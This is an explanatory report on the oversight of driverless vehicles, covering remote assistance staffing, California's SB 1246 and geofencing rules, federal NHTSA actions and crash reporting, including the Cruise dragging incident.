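### Who the remote workers are

On February 3, 2026, Senator Markey wrote to seven companies about the remote workers who answer their cars' requests. He asked where the workers were, what qualifications they had, and how long signals took to travel between them and the cars.

Waymo was the only one of the seven with remote workers overseas. About half of its assistants work in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The smaller US team that deals with emergency responders also arranges towing. A blackout can therefore cause separate shortages of assistants to help the cars and emergency staff to answer dispatchers.

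Waymo requires its workers in the Philippines to have a local driving licence but not an American one. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey objected that passing a foreign test does not show that someone knows American traffic rules. Interiano told the senator that Aurora requires a US licence, at least five years of driving history and a clean record. California allows Waymo's practice. The state's regulations require remote staff to hold a valid licence, and the DMV confirmed to the State Assembly that a foreign one counts.

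A US licence is a reasonable requirement for someone advising a car at a dark American intersection, but a company could fairly easily teach and test the relevant traffic rules itself. Markey's office did not compare the errors of workers with and without US licences, so its findings cannot show whether the licence makes a difference.

The companies' average one-way connection delays ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. Waymo's averaged 150 milliseconds for workers in the United States and 250 for those overseas. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, averaged 100 to 140 milliseconds, but its worst case was 500. Motional's signals took 300 milliseconds to get from the car to the worker and 80 to return. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures.

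Markey's office cited research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledged that no research had identified a dangerous delay for remote assistance. The two jobs need different standards because an extra tenth of a second hardly matters when an assistant is confirming that a stationary car may cross an intersection, but matters much more when someone is steering. At 10 miles per hour, the top speed at which Tesla's staff can drive remotely, a car covers more than four feet in 300 milliseconds. Tesla's missing delay figure is a more serious omission than Aurora's because Aurora does not allow remote driving.

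Several companies told Markey that a car often pulls over if it cannot reach a remote worker in time. This is sensible when one car loses its connection, but if the network fails across a city, many cars may stop at once and nobody will be able to send them instructions.

Markey (2026) asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to investigate the companies' remote operations. He acknowledged in his letter that remote workers "are not inherently unsafe" and may be an important backup. He also promised a bill to set standards for their location, qualifications and connection delays (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

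### What SB 1246 requires

In California, the blackout became a central argument for Senate Bill 1246, written by State Senator Dave Cortese. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 30, 2026, and its provisions take effect on July 1, 2028. The bill keeps the 30-second rule and adds duties that apply after someone answers.

A manufacturer will have to send a local incident technician immediately when it learns that one of its vehicles has crashed, become immobilized or obstructed traffic and needs help on site. It must do the same when an emergency official or a 911 center asks for one. Emergency officials here include parking and traffic enforcement staff. The technician must have the authority to deal with officials on the company's behalf and be able to drive the vehicle away or tow it. If a vehicle has no steering wheel or pedals, remote staff must be able to put it in neutral, make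 it move as an official directs, or turn it off.

If a shared failure disables a substantial number of a company's vehicles in one city or county, the company must immediately tell local authorities the vehicles' locations and condition. It must also send technicians, where appropriate, to vehicles it cannot recover remotely. An earlier draft would have covered any event that could affect "multiple" vehicles, wherever they were. Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) warned that this could overwhelm emergency officials with notices about minor incidents.

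The San Francisco blackout would probably count as a shared failure under the final wording, even if a company objected that the utility caused it. The definition covers conditions arising from shared software, and the cars stopped partly because they all used the same confirmation procedure.

Manufacturers must also arrange enough communications capacity for the largest number of remote sessions they expect at once. They set that number from their own hazard analysis and planning, so a company that does not consider a citywide blackout can set it too low. The staffing requirement is stricter, because remote workers must be able to respond immediately to every call or incident for which someone requests their support. The exception is when a wider telecommunications failure beyond the manufacturer's direct control cuts off the vehicle's mobile connection. In a serious earthquake, responders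 might therefore have to depend on technicians reaching the vehicles in person.

Early versions of the bill included a 1-to-3 staffing ratio and a 10-minute arrival rule, but the final version kept neither. The table shows how these and other provisions changed.

| Subject | Earlier versions | Signed law |
|---|---|---|
| Staffing | One remote worker for every three passenger vehicles, later for every five | No ratio |
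| Technician's arrival | Within 10 minutes, later within 20 minutes at least 90% of the time | Immediate dispatch, with DMV guidelines on reasonable arrival times |
| Remote drivers | In the United States, with a California licence | In the United States, with a licence valid in California |
| Remote assistants | In the United States, with a California licence | No new location or licence requirement |
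| Obstruction fines | $1,000 for a drivable vehicle after 5 minutes, and more in other cases | Up to $10,000 for obstructing emergency or police work for over 30 minutes after a technician is requested |

The change for remote assistants matters most to Waymo. The legislature declares in the act's findings that people "providing remote input" to vehicles must be in the United States, but the binding provision covers only remote drivers. Waymo says it employs only remote assistants, so it can apparently keep its workers in the Philippines.

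The Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026) gives the reasons for narrowing the rule. Only California residents can get a California licence, so the original version would have excluded Americans elsewhere, and the US Supreme Court has generally been skeptical of residency requirements for jobs. The committee also thought that assistants did not need a US licence because they do not drive. SEIU California, the union that sponsored the bill, argued that the jobs should be in the United States because driverless cars were replacing American drivers, an argument that would apply however well overseas workers performed.

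The committee also recommended dropping the staffing ratio. It cited a study by Bogg and Birrell, who found that people supervised automated vehicles best when they had five to watch and could cope with up to nine for a while. Supervisors with only three tended to micromanage and mistake normal driving for a problem. By this measure, the 1-to-3 ratio in the first version of the bill would have given each supervisor too few vehicles. But Bogg and Birrell studied continuous monitoring, whereas Waymo's assistants answer requests, so the results do not establish the right ratio for Waymo.

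In the invented fleet of 100 vehicles, a 1-to-5 ratio would supply exactly the 20 workers needed in the blackout, but this match depends on the numbers in the example. A ratio does not reflect how often the vehicles need help, and it would penalize a company that had made its cars less likely to all request help at once. Requiring companies to respond immediately to every call is better in principle, provided that someone checks whether they can do it when calls suddenly surge.

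The committee considered a fixed arrival time unreasonable because traffic is unpredictable. The version with a 20-minute limit, which companies had to meet 90 percent of the time, already made some allowance for bad traffic. The DMV now has until July 1, 2028 to adopt guidelines that account for location, severity, road conditions and fleet size. It must also consider whether the manufacturer has enough technicians to handle several incidents at once, the problem that overwhelmed Waymo's remote staff in San Francisco.

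### The fines

A city attorney or county counsel will be able to sue under SB 1246, and any penalties go to the city or county that brings the case. A court can impose up to $5,000 for each failure to send a technician or give notice of a fleetwide failure, and up to $10,000 for each commercial vehicle that obstructs emergency or police operations for more than 30 minutes. The court must consider how serious the violation was and whether it was a repeat, and may consider circumstances beyond the company's control.

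The 30 minutes start when an emergency official requests a technician. That may be well after the vehicle begins to block the road, so even a long blockage could escape the larger fine. In August 2025, a driverless car stopped near a grass fire outside Redwood City, and a highway patrol officer took about 30 minutes to get into it and move it, according to Senator Dave Cortese's office (*Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*). Unless the officer had requested a technician almost immediately, the company would have owed nothing for the obstruction.

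Officials can request a technician through the emergency line or the vehicle's voice link, but a jammed phone line can keep them from getting through. The wording does not settle whether a dispatcher who spends 53 minutes on hold has made a request by placing the call, though a court might decide that this is enough. The company would still have to send a technician if its own systems reported that the vehicle was obstructing traffic.

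The DMV enforces the 30-second rule and the communications requirement through permits. It cannot renew a permit or approve an expansion of the operational design domain unless the manufacturer certifies full compliance. The new fines do not apply directly to breaches of these two requirements, which are in a different part of the vehicle code.

The fines are also small for a large company. If SB 1246 had been in force during the blackout, Waymo could have owed at most $30,000 in obstruction fines for the three cars known to have hindered emergency services. Fines for failing to send technicians could have added more, since at least 63 cars needed retrieval. Even so, a company might find it cheaper to pay occasional fines than to keep enough technicians on duty for a rare disaster.

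### The dispute over the law

The Reason Foundation, a libertarian research group, objected to the bill in April 2026, when its requirements were still much stricter. The group's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* (2026) argued that the bill's rules were rigid and prescriptive, and departed from performance-based regulation, which sets a result and lets companies decide how to achieve it. The group also argued that the bill would reset the two-year process that began with AB 1777, the 2024 law that created the 30-second rule. The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association likewise wanted the legislature to wait until the new rules had taken effect.

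Cortese replied that the DMV's regulations were not enough without transparency and enforceable accountability (Office of Senator Dave Cortese, *Senator Dave Cortese Responds to California DMV Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*, 2026). Conklin argued on behalf of the state's cities, in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* (2026), that existing law did not require companies to send anyone to the scene of a crash or obstruction, so local emergency workers could be left to solve the problem. SEIU California added that the blackout had already shown that the existing framework was inadequate for the number of cars on the road.

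The objection to prescriptive rules was strong against the staffing ratio, which would have fixed the number of workers whether or not that got cars moving faster. It is much weaker against the signed law, which mostly specifies what a company must be able to do. Conklin's point also counters part of the industry's case for waiting. Even perfect compliance with the 30-second rule would not put a technician beside a car that remote staff could not move.

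The argument for waiting is stronger on staffing, because the 30-second rule might by itself push companies to hire enough people. But to find out, the state would need to know how long callers spend on hold. The immobilization reports that manufacturers now file with the DMV must include how long each vehicle was stopped and whether it blocked responders. The State Assembly's list of the reports' contents does not include how long a dispatcher spent on hold.

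## How driverless vehicles are kept out of emergency scenes

Moving a stuck robotaxi takes a responder's time even when the company answers immediately, so it is better to keep the car away from the scene. Officials can tell the company to keep its fleet out of an area, which California calls emergency geofencing. The company can also build vehicles that detect an emergency scene and follow directions from the people running it. Because geofencing takes effect only after someone sends a message, detection can help a car respond to an emergency that no dispatcher has mapped yet.

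### Who can send a directive, and what it contains

A geofence is a boundary drawn on a digital map. California's geofencing rule, which Counsel Stack's *California § 38751* (2024) reproduces, lets an "emergency response official" order driverless vehicles to leave or avoid an area. These officials include, but are not limited to, dispatchers, police officers and other first responders.

There must be an emergency, meaning a sudden and unexpected event that demands immediate action to protect life, health, property or essential public services. A planned parade would not qualify, even if robotaxis clogged the route. On July 4, 2026, three days after the rule took effect, many Waymo cars sat idle in heavy San Francisco traffic, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026). Holiday congestion probably would not qualify either,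 unless it was delaying an ambulance.

The message must identify a location, for example by street address, intersection or coordinates. It must also give an initial duration, based on a reasonable assessment of the emergency, and an official can later extend that duration. The statute sets no maximum duration or size. It also does not require the official to say how far the area extends, so if a dispatcher sends only an intersection, the company may not know how many blocks to close.

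The official sends the directive to the company, and the company instructs its vehicles. The official can use any "commonly available" means of communication, presumably including phone or email. The statute does not create a shared channel, so a dispatcher in a city with three robotaxi companies may have to send three separate messages during an emergency.

Agencies also need to prepare, because once an official gives notice that they want to use geofencing, the manufacturer has 30 business days to explain how to send it messages. An agency that gave notice on July 1 might have waited until mid-August.

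### The two-minute duty

The manufacturer must "issue direction to its fleet to leave or avoid the area identified" within two minutes of receiving a directive. At 25 miles per hour, a car covers about eight-tenths of a mile in that time, so a car well outside the area when the dispatcher sends the directive could drive into it before the manufacturer has to act.

The two-minute limit applies to sending the instruction, and the statute sets no deadline for clearing the area. When California DMV announced its regulations in April, it described a stronger rule, under which vehicles already inside the area must exit and no others may enter. But the regulation itself, in *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, uses the statute's weaker wording. California DMV explained in its statement of reasons that it changed an earlier draft's definition of the avoidance area after commenters objected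 that the draft went further than the law.

A company that sends the instruction after 90 seconds has met the two-minute duty, even if one of its cars stays at the scene for an hour. But the DMV warned that it could restrict or suspend permits when vehicles violate a directive, depending on the circumstances.

The statute's enforcement is weaker for geofencing than for the emergency phone line because the certification a manufacturer needs to renew its permit does not cover geofencing. The DMV's testing rules partly make up for this by requiring applicants to certify that they will meet the two-minute limit. That certification covers only vehicles under 10,001 pounds, although the statute's geofencing duty also applies to heavier trucks.

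### Vehicles and passengers already inside

An empty car can drive out if the road ahead is clear, but not if fire engines have hemmed it in. Trying to leave could make matters worse if the only way out crosses a fire hose. An officer at the scene might also have told the car to stay where it is while the company is telling the whole fleet to leave. The statute does not settle which instruction prevails. Giving priority to the officer would be sensible, because the officer can see what is in the car's path.

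The geofencing provisions do not mention passengers, so the company has to decide whether to drive them out of the area, drop them off at its edge or finish the trip. Dropping them off may be fine for a commuter, but not for someone in a wheelchair or someone trying to reach a hospital inside the boundary. Remote staff can ask passengers what they need, because California requires a way for them to talk to passengers when something goes wrong.

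A directive could also strand people who have not yet been picked up. If a wildfire threatens a neighborhood, an official might want to keep empty robotaxis out while residents without cars are trying to book one to escape. The statute provides for a message directing vehicles to leave or avoid an area, but not for one that lets in vehicles picking up evacuees. Officials would have to arrange an exception with the company separately or make the restricted area smaller.

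### Why the company must check who sent it

Someone imitating a dispatcher could issue a false directive that strands passengers, shuts a company out of a profitable district or pushes hundreds of cars onto surrounding streets. Robotaxis carry cameras, so a burglar might also want them off a particular block.

The statute does not explain how a company should confirm that a message is genuine. The nearest requirement is in the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, which requires manufacturers to certify that their vehicles meet industry standards for defending against cyberattacks and "false vehicle control commands". A forged directive could get past such defenses if the company's staff believed it and sent the vehicles a genuine command.

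The two minutes start when the message arrives and include any time the company spends verifying it. During the 30-day preparation period, the company could give each agency an account, a password or a number to call back, so that it can recognize a genuine message immediately. But the list of officials who may send directives is so broad that some will not have enrolled before they need to send one.

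When a message comes from an unknown sender, a company could close a small area to its vehicles at once, but call the agency's dispatch center before closing anything larger, such as half a city for a day. Avoiding a few blocks unnecessarily for ten minutes does little harm, while ignoring a real directive could put a car in an ambulance's path.

### Use since July 2026

News coverage since July 1 does not appear to describe any California official sending a directive under the new law. Officials may still have sent one, since a directive that worked would give reporters little to write about. San Francisco's fire chief, Dean Crispen, told ABC7 San Francisco in late July that "a lot of these things are already in place" in the city. He was discussing a federal bill that includes geofencing, but did not single out that part.

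The best evidence comes from the avoidance zones that Waymo set up after the Austin shooting, a less formal arrangement. Council members called Waymo slow, and Waymo disputed this, but neither side published times that would settle the matter. California's new immobilization reports may not help much, because companies don't have to state in them whether a directive was in force.

The most useful measurement would be the time between an official's message and the last car leaving the area. A city could measure this in a drill.

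### What a vehicle has to recognize

Geofencing is of little use in the first minutes of an emergency, or when the emergency is moving, such as an ambulance driving through traffic. In these situations the vehicle has to identify what is happening from sights and sounds.

Flashing lights show that an emergency vehicle is near, but a parked police car may be closing the road or just stopped for a traffic ticket. Cones and flares mark a temporary boundary that overrides the lanes on the driverless car's map. A hand signal is a movement, so the car has to follow it over time and judge whether it is meant for the car or for the truck behind it. To obey a spoken order, the car must pick out the words over sirens and turn an instruction like "back up to the corner" into a path.

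Tandon and colleagues note that police may overrule traffic signals, stop vehicles in the middle of an intersection or direct them through a lane they would not normally use. A car trained never to run a red light must therefore do so when an officer waves it through, and it must stay stopped at a green light if the officer holds up a palm.

This makes it important to know who is giving the order. A pedestrian waving to a friend may make a similar gesture to an officer's, and anyone can buy a reflective vest. Some people without police uniforms, such as road workers, do have authority to direct traffic. Tandon and colleagues therefore want the driving system to estimate its confidence in both the meaning of a gesture and its "source legitimacy", meaning whether the person has the right to give the order. A forged geofencing directive poses the same problem, except that here the car has only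 seconds to decide and cannot call back to verify the order.

### How well recognition works

Tandon and colleagues cite an experimental system that recognized traffic controllers' gestures almost 97 percent of the time and took about 0.625 seconds to decide. A car going 25 miles per hour travels about 23 feet in that time, which is acceptable if it detects the officer from far enough away. The error rate of about 3 percent is harder to accept. If it held on the street, a fleet would misread about 30 of every 1,000 gestures.

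The real error rate could be much higher, because the researchers tested the system under controlled conditions with a limited set of standard gestures. Emergency scenes are often dark, smoky or crowded, and a firefighter with a hose in one hand will not give a standard signal. AI models that interpret images and language together can use more of the context, but they still struggle with pedestrians' moving gestures. Some commercial robotaxis now respond to police gestures, according to a review by the testing company TÜV SÜD that Tandon and colleagues cite, but this is far from reliably obeying an officer at a fire.

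Technology for following spoken orders is at an earlier stage. Researchers have built collections of driving scenes paired with instructions such as "pull over at the curb", and have trained models to find the object or place an instruction refers to. These models generally treat each instruction as valid and clear, but at a real scene a firefighter and a police officer may shout different instructions.

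Agencies can help keep driverless vehicles out of emergency scenes by publishing road closures as data. The US Department of Transportation's Work Zone Data Exchange does this for lane closures and detours, so a vehicle can learn about a closure without recognizing every cone. Its coverage is limited because it depends on local agencies taking part, and it suits planned roadworks better than sudden emergencies such as shootings.

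A manufacturer applying to test driverless vehicles in California certifies that its system "is designed to detect and respond to" active emergency vehicles and first responders as traffic law requires. The California DMV regulation names three sections of the vehicle code in particular, on yielding to emergency vehicles, passing stationary ones and following them. None covers hand signals, although a separate certification covers traffic law as a whole. The state does not require a vehicle to pass a test of how it responds to gestures.

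The rules are more explicit for heavy trucks. Their manufacturers must certify that the driving system and remote staff can recognize and comply with police and vehicle inspectors during an inspection. Remote staff must also obey an officer's commands in a traffic stop and may not move the truck unless an officer tells them to. Passenger cars encounter officers directing traffic far more often than they encounter inspectors, so there is a good case for holding these cars to an equally explicit requirement.

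### Perception, planning and control failures

*When Stopping Fails*, a survey by Tandon and colleagues, sorts publicly reported incidents by whether the driving system's perception, planning or control seems to have failed. Perception uses cameras, radar and laser sensors to identify what is around the vehicle. Planning chooses a path that avoids collisions and obeys traffic law. Control steers, brakes and accelerates to follow that path.

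One report describes vehicles driving through emergency scenes and into downed wires. The survey classifies this as a perception failure because the vehicles apparently did not recognize the danger. In a planning failure in Austin, several vehicles had reason to pull over during severe weather but stopped where they partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in San Francisco's North Beach neighborhood. The survey treats this as a control failure because they stopped in travel lanes and could not clear the road.

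These categories are useful because each suggests a different fix. Better cameras would not have helped the cars in Austin if they detected the ramp but their software did not classify blocking it as a problem.

The assignments are less certain. Seven of the 11 entries in the survey's table carry two labels, and the causes come from news reports, hearings and public filings rather than the vehicles' own data. An outsider watching a car fail to respond to an officer's gesture cannot tell whether it did not detect the gesture, misinterpreted it, or recognized it but had no way to act on it. Tandon and colleagues classify the 2022 San Francisco police stop, in which the car moved again, as a control failure, but one improvement they suggest is understanding spoken instructions, which has more to do with perception.

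The sample is also small and uneven. Five of the entries come from a single California Assembly hearing in April 2024, and another concerns a food delivery robot. Tandon and colleagues acknowledge that the list is incomplete, which they attribute to the lack of a central reporting system.

### When stopping is the wrong choice

The survey's central argument is that a stop that is safe for the vehicle can be unsafe for the scene around it. A stationary car can get in an ambulance's way. It can also block other drivers' view of a hazard, which Tandon and colleagues say happened during the severe weather in Austin.

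They agree that a car should still stop as soon as possible if it has a mechanical failure or bad weather has degraded its sensors. A stationary car is easier for a responder to approach, and it cannot drive into a crowd after misreading a gesture. A car that keeps moving when its software cannot interpret a fire scene may run over a hose, a wire or a person.

One of the survey's own examples supports stopping. The survey's text describes a driverless car that pinned a pedestrian under a tire, and attributes the additional harm to the car's sudden stop. But according to its table, the car dragged the pedestrian, so at least some of the harm came from movement. When someone may be under a driverless car, the car should stay still until a person has checked underneath.

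Whether a stationary car should move depends on how likely each choice is to be wrong and how much harm the mistake would do. Suppose its software estimates a 97 percent chance that an officer wants it to move. Staying is then about 32 times as likely to be wrong as moving, so moving is the better choice only if wrongly moving would do less than about 32 times as much harm as wrongly staying. Hitting a firefighter is far more than 32 times as bad as delaying a delivery van for a minute, so the car should wait if a firefighter is ahead and only a van is behind. If it is blocking an ambulance and the road ahead is visibly empty, it should go.

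The car needs to identify what it is blocking as well as interpret gestures. Stopping when uncertain is a good first response, but the car shouldn't stay stopped for ten minutes. Creeping forward at walking pace greatly reduces the harm from a mistake.

California's deployment rules require a manufacturer to describe how its vehicle can stop safely after a system failure, including by moving away from active travel lanes "to the extent practicable". The California DMV applies this requirement to failures that endanger occupants or other road users, so it may not cover a car that is working normally but does not recognize an officer's instructions. The main remedy in that case is still a remote worker, and many cars waited too long for one during the San Francisco blackout.

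### The NHTSA letter

On July 8, 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) wrote to the developers of driverless systems about vehicles it had documented driving into active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, and failing to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and cones (NHTSA, 2026). The agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, called the inability to handle such situations a "functional insufficiency" and denied that emergency scenes were rare "edge cases".

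A system has a "functional insufficiency", in safety engineers' terms, when none of its parts are broken but its design or performance is inadequate for the situation. A company criticized for one cannot defend itself by showing that every sensor was working, and it cannot easily blame bad luck, because any car that drives in a city all day will eventually encounter a fire engine.

*Green Lights and Red Flags*, an alert from the law firm Holland & Knight (Fischer, 2026), described the letter as a call to action rather than a binding rule, because it named no company and set no performance standard. The letter also gave no count of incidents, so readers cannot tell from it whether the problem was growing faster than the fleets. NHTSA did warn that it would use its enforcement powers against developers that failed to address significant safety concerns.

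NHTSA promised to schedule meetings by the end of July to hear the companies' solutions. On July 31, Fischer wrote only that the agency had said it would schedule the meetings, so it is unclear what the companies proposed. On July 30, NHTSA announced a public docket for new federal guidance on subjects including interactions with emergency responders. The last such guidance dates from 2017.

The agency is also funding work on a national performance standard through a three-year, $5 million partnership with SAE Industry Technologies Consortia. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* says any such standard must meet strict legal requirements for objectivity. This will be difficult for hand signals, because a repeatable test has to specify the gesture, clothing, distance and light, and a developer could then train its cars to pass only that test. A draft standard from the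 engineering association IEEE, which Tandon and colleagues describe, is broader and proposes scenarios and measurements for judging whether people on the road can understand and predict a vehicle's behavior.

The letter and the promised meetings did not solve the problem quickly. In September the San Diego City Council called for more safeguards (Trevellyan, 2026, *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis*). In November a Waymo car tried to get around highway patrol vehicles on a freeway.

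### The proposed federal act

In late July 2026, Representative Kevin Mullin, a California Democrat, introduced the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, which would turn much of what NHTSA requested into law. The table compares the bill's main terms, as Fischer describes them, with California's current rules.

| Subject | California | Proposed federal act |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency phone line | Answer within 30 seconds | Answer within 30 seconds, at all hours |
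| Geofencing | Instruct the fleet within two minutes | Comply within two minutes |
| Longest avoidance period | No stated limit | 72 hours |
| Recognizing responders | Manufacturer certifies its design | NHTSA sets minimum performance standards within two years |
| Main penalty | Restriction or loss of permit | Civil penalties |

The performance standards would be the largest change, because they could require companies to show that their vehicles support responders' work. A federal geofencing process could also spare dispatchers from learning each company's system, and it could include a common way to verify who sent a request.

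Companies would also have to give responders a standard emergency guide and rescue sheet, and update them within five days of a material change.

Waymo, the largest operator, supports the bill. Officials told ABC7 San Francisco that the company already does much of what the bill would require, so compliance might cost Waymo less than it would cost a new competitor. Waymo's support is therefore weak evidence that the requirements are demanding, though this does not make them wrong.

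If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, it lapses and Mullin or someone else will have to reintroduce it. Fischer suggested that lawmakers could instead add its provisions to the law that funds surface transportation. The Department of Transportation wants that law to create a voluntary program for automated vehicles that would override state rules. Depending on its wording, the program could leave California's geofencing rule intact or replace it before anyone has learned how well it works.

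## How incidents are reported, and what the robotaxi record shows

Regulators learn about most robotaxi crashes from the company whose vehicle crashed. The vehicle has no driver to call the police, but its cameras and sensors usually record the collision, and the company can learn of it almost immediately. NHTSA orders companies to report these crashes. California collects the same information and, under its 2026 rules, also requires reports on vehicles that get stuck without hitting anything.

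### The federal crash order

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) applies to the manufacturers and operators on an attached list, which includes Aurora, Kodiak and PlusAI. It took effect on June 16, 2025, and lasts until April 2028.

A company must report a crash if its driving system was engaged at any time during the crash or the 30 seconds before it. The 30-second window keeps a company from leaving out a crash because the system switched off just before the impact. A "crash" requires a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. The robotaxi itself does not have to touch anything. When a robotaxi brakes suddenly and two cars behind it collide, the order covers the crash if someone alleges that the braking contributed.

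The company has five calendar days to report a crash if anyone died or went to a hospital, if a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, if an airbag deployed, or if a vehicle had to be towed. It has until the 15th of the following month to report other crashes that probably caused more than $1,000 in property damage. The same deadline applies to crashes with less damage if the robotaxi hit something or was the only vehicle involved.

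The five days start when the company has "notice" of the crash, which can come from an unverified news story or customer complaint, so first reports may be incomplete. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, a guide to the order and its data, explains that a company must update a report when it receives new information but does not have to seek it out.

The plan that NHTSA (2021) described gave companies one day to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to a hospital or involved a vulnerable road user, and required an update after ten days. The second amendment, effective May 15, 2023, added a five-day report for less serious crashes, according to the lawyers Walters and Watkins (2023). The present order allows five days even for a fatal crash. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, to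 a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

Carmakers want to narrow the order further. In a May 2026 letter to NHTSA, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a trade group, objected that the data lack context and mileage and are a growing burden to collect. It asked for five business days to report instead of five calendar days, a five-second window instead of 30 seconds, and no reports of minor damage.

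The group is right about mileage, but the obvious remedy is to collect it. Its complaint about the burden mainly concerns driver-assistance systems in privately owned cars, whose manufacturers must sort through thousands of claims to find out which crashes involved the system. A robotaxi company can find out much more easily because it runs its own fleet. The group also said it would support a national data repository with a ban on separate state and local reporting. The ban would end California's reports on stuck vehicles, which NHTSA's order does not require.

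### What California collects

California has required crash reports from companies testing automated vehicles since 2014. Until this year, companies with a deployment permit, which allows commercial service, did not have to file these reports, although the DMV received their crash data anyway. The California State Assembly paper explains that the new rules require both groups to report in the federal format. Companies must keep sending this data to the DMV even if NHTSA revokes its own reporting order.

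The new rules also abolish disengagement reports, which counted the times a test vehicle's driving system failed and switched off or a test driver had to take over for safety. A company could lower its count by testing on easier roads or by telling drivers to wait longer before intervening, though the longer wait would have made testing more dangerous. The reports also did not cover commercial services.

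Companies must instead report immobilizations, failures that keep the driving system from working reliably, and total miles traveled. The mileage will let researchers calculate rates for every company in California, which they cannot do from the federal reports.

Companies must also report hard braking by test vehicles, which means slowing by at least 3 meters per second (about 7 miles per hour) while decelerating at more than 0.5 g for half a second or longer. Sudden braking matters because other drivers often hit automated vehicles from behind. Rear-end collisions made up 58 percent of the automated-vehicle crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022. But the rule applies only on roads with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or more, and it exempts vehicles operating under a deployment permit, so it will not cover hard braking in Waymo's commercial service.

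An immobilization report must contain:

- the road's speed limit
- how many minutes the vehicle was stopped before a human at the scene or a remote driver drove it
- what the company tried before a human took over
- whether the vehicle was blocking an active emergency vehicle or a first responder
- whether it was interfering with the scene of an active emergency
- whether it stopped on rail tracks
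- whether several of the manufacturer's vehicles were immobilized at once

This list is good for measuring obstruction, but it omits the cause. In 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilized robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their hoods. A report with only these items would make such a stop look like a software failure.

The DMV also uses the reports from a company's testing to decide whether it may start a commercial service. The California DMV regulations require a company applying for its first deployment permit for driverless vehicles to submit a summary of its immobilizations over the previous 12 months, along with its federal crash reports.

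### The Cruise crash

All of these reports depend on the company's honesty. The robotaxi company Cruise showed what can happen when a report leaves something out.

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked, struck her and stopped. Because its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, the car then tried to reach a minimal risk condition by pulling over, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour.

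The car's cameras had recorded all of this. A clip that ended at the first stop would show a human driver committing a crime and a robotaxi braking hard. The next few seconds showed the robotaxi injuring the woman further. Cruise therefore had a much stronger interest in officials seeing the first part than the second.

Cruise met DMV officials the next day. In its suspension order three weeks later, the DMV wrote that the footage it saw ended at the first stop and that Cruise did not mention any later movement. The department learned of the dragging from another government agency, asked for the rest of the video and received it on October 13. Cruise insisted that it had shown the full video.

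The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that employees had meant to play the full video at their meetings with officials, but that poor internet connections had probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly. Even so, the firm found that nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging at those meetings, though more than 100 employees already knew about it. The California State Assembly paper repeats a more damaging claim, that Cruise paused the video before the dragging.

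Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging. The order in force at the time required a fast report, but this did not ensure a complete one. In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. Two months later, it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine.

Losing its permits did Cruise more damage. The DMV suspended them on October 24, 2023, because it considered the cars unsafe and found that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise never got its driverless permits back. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in late 2024, and it was announced in February 2025 that the passenger service would not return. Because the DMV gave both reasons, it is impossible to know whether Cruise would have survived if it had described the dragging on the first day, but it would have avoided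 the penalties for its reports.

### What evidence to keep, and who should hold it

California's recording rule would not have guaranteed the most important part of the Cruise video. The California DMV requires deployed vehicles to have a recorder that stores sensor data for the 30 seconds before a collision, but the dragging happened after the collision. Cruise had kept the later footage, but a company that recorded only the legal minimum would have had no footage of the dragging.

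The recording should start before the first impact and continue until a responder or the company has secured the vehicle. It should include video from every camera, because a person under the car may not be visible from the front. It should also include the driving system's log of what it detected and planned. Video could show that the Cruise car moved, but investigators needed the log to learn that the software had misclassified the collision.

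If remote staff were involved, the company should preserve records of what they saw, what they told the vehicle and when. Without those records, investigators could not tell whether the remote assistant gave bad advice or the driving system rejected good advice. The company should also preserve the software version the car was running at the time of the incident, since a later update could change how the car behaves.

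The company will hold the original data because its vehicle makes the recording, but it should not have the only copy. After a crash that kills or seriously injures someone, the company could send the complete file to the DMV and NHTSA within a day, without waiting for a request. Officials could then watch the recording on their own equipment as many times as they need.

Regulators can keep the files confidential if companies object that submitting them would expose trade secrets and footage of injured people. There would not be many files, since companies have reported 218 injury crashes nationwide since 2021, or less than one a week. For minor crashes, a company could keep the video but immediately file its cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the video that would come out different if anyone edited the video. In a later dispute, investigators could use the hash to check that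 the company had handed over the original.

Neither the DMV nor NHTSA appears to require companies to submit video of every serious crash. The federal form has a field for what data are available, but the order does not require companies to attach video. A company would have to describe something like the dragging in the form's written narrative. It can ask NHTSA to keep that narrative confidential, so the public might not see the full text that NHTSA receives.

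### Crash and injury figures

The federal reports count crashes but don't show how often robotaxis crash per mile. In the 12 months before June 2026, companies reported 927 crashes, according to the California State Assembly paper. Since 2021, they have reported 218 injury crashes, plus two deaths. Of the injury crashes, 183 caused minor injuries and seven caused serious ones. Of all crashes reported since 2021, 1,352 were in California, 435 in Arizona and 237 in Texas.

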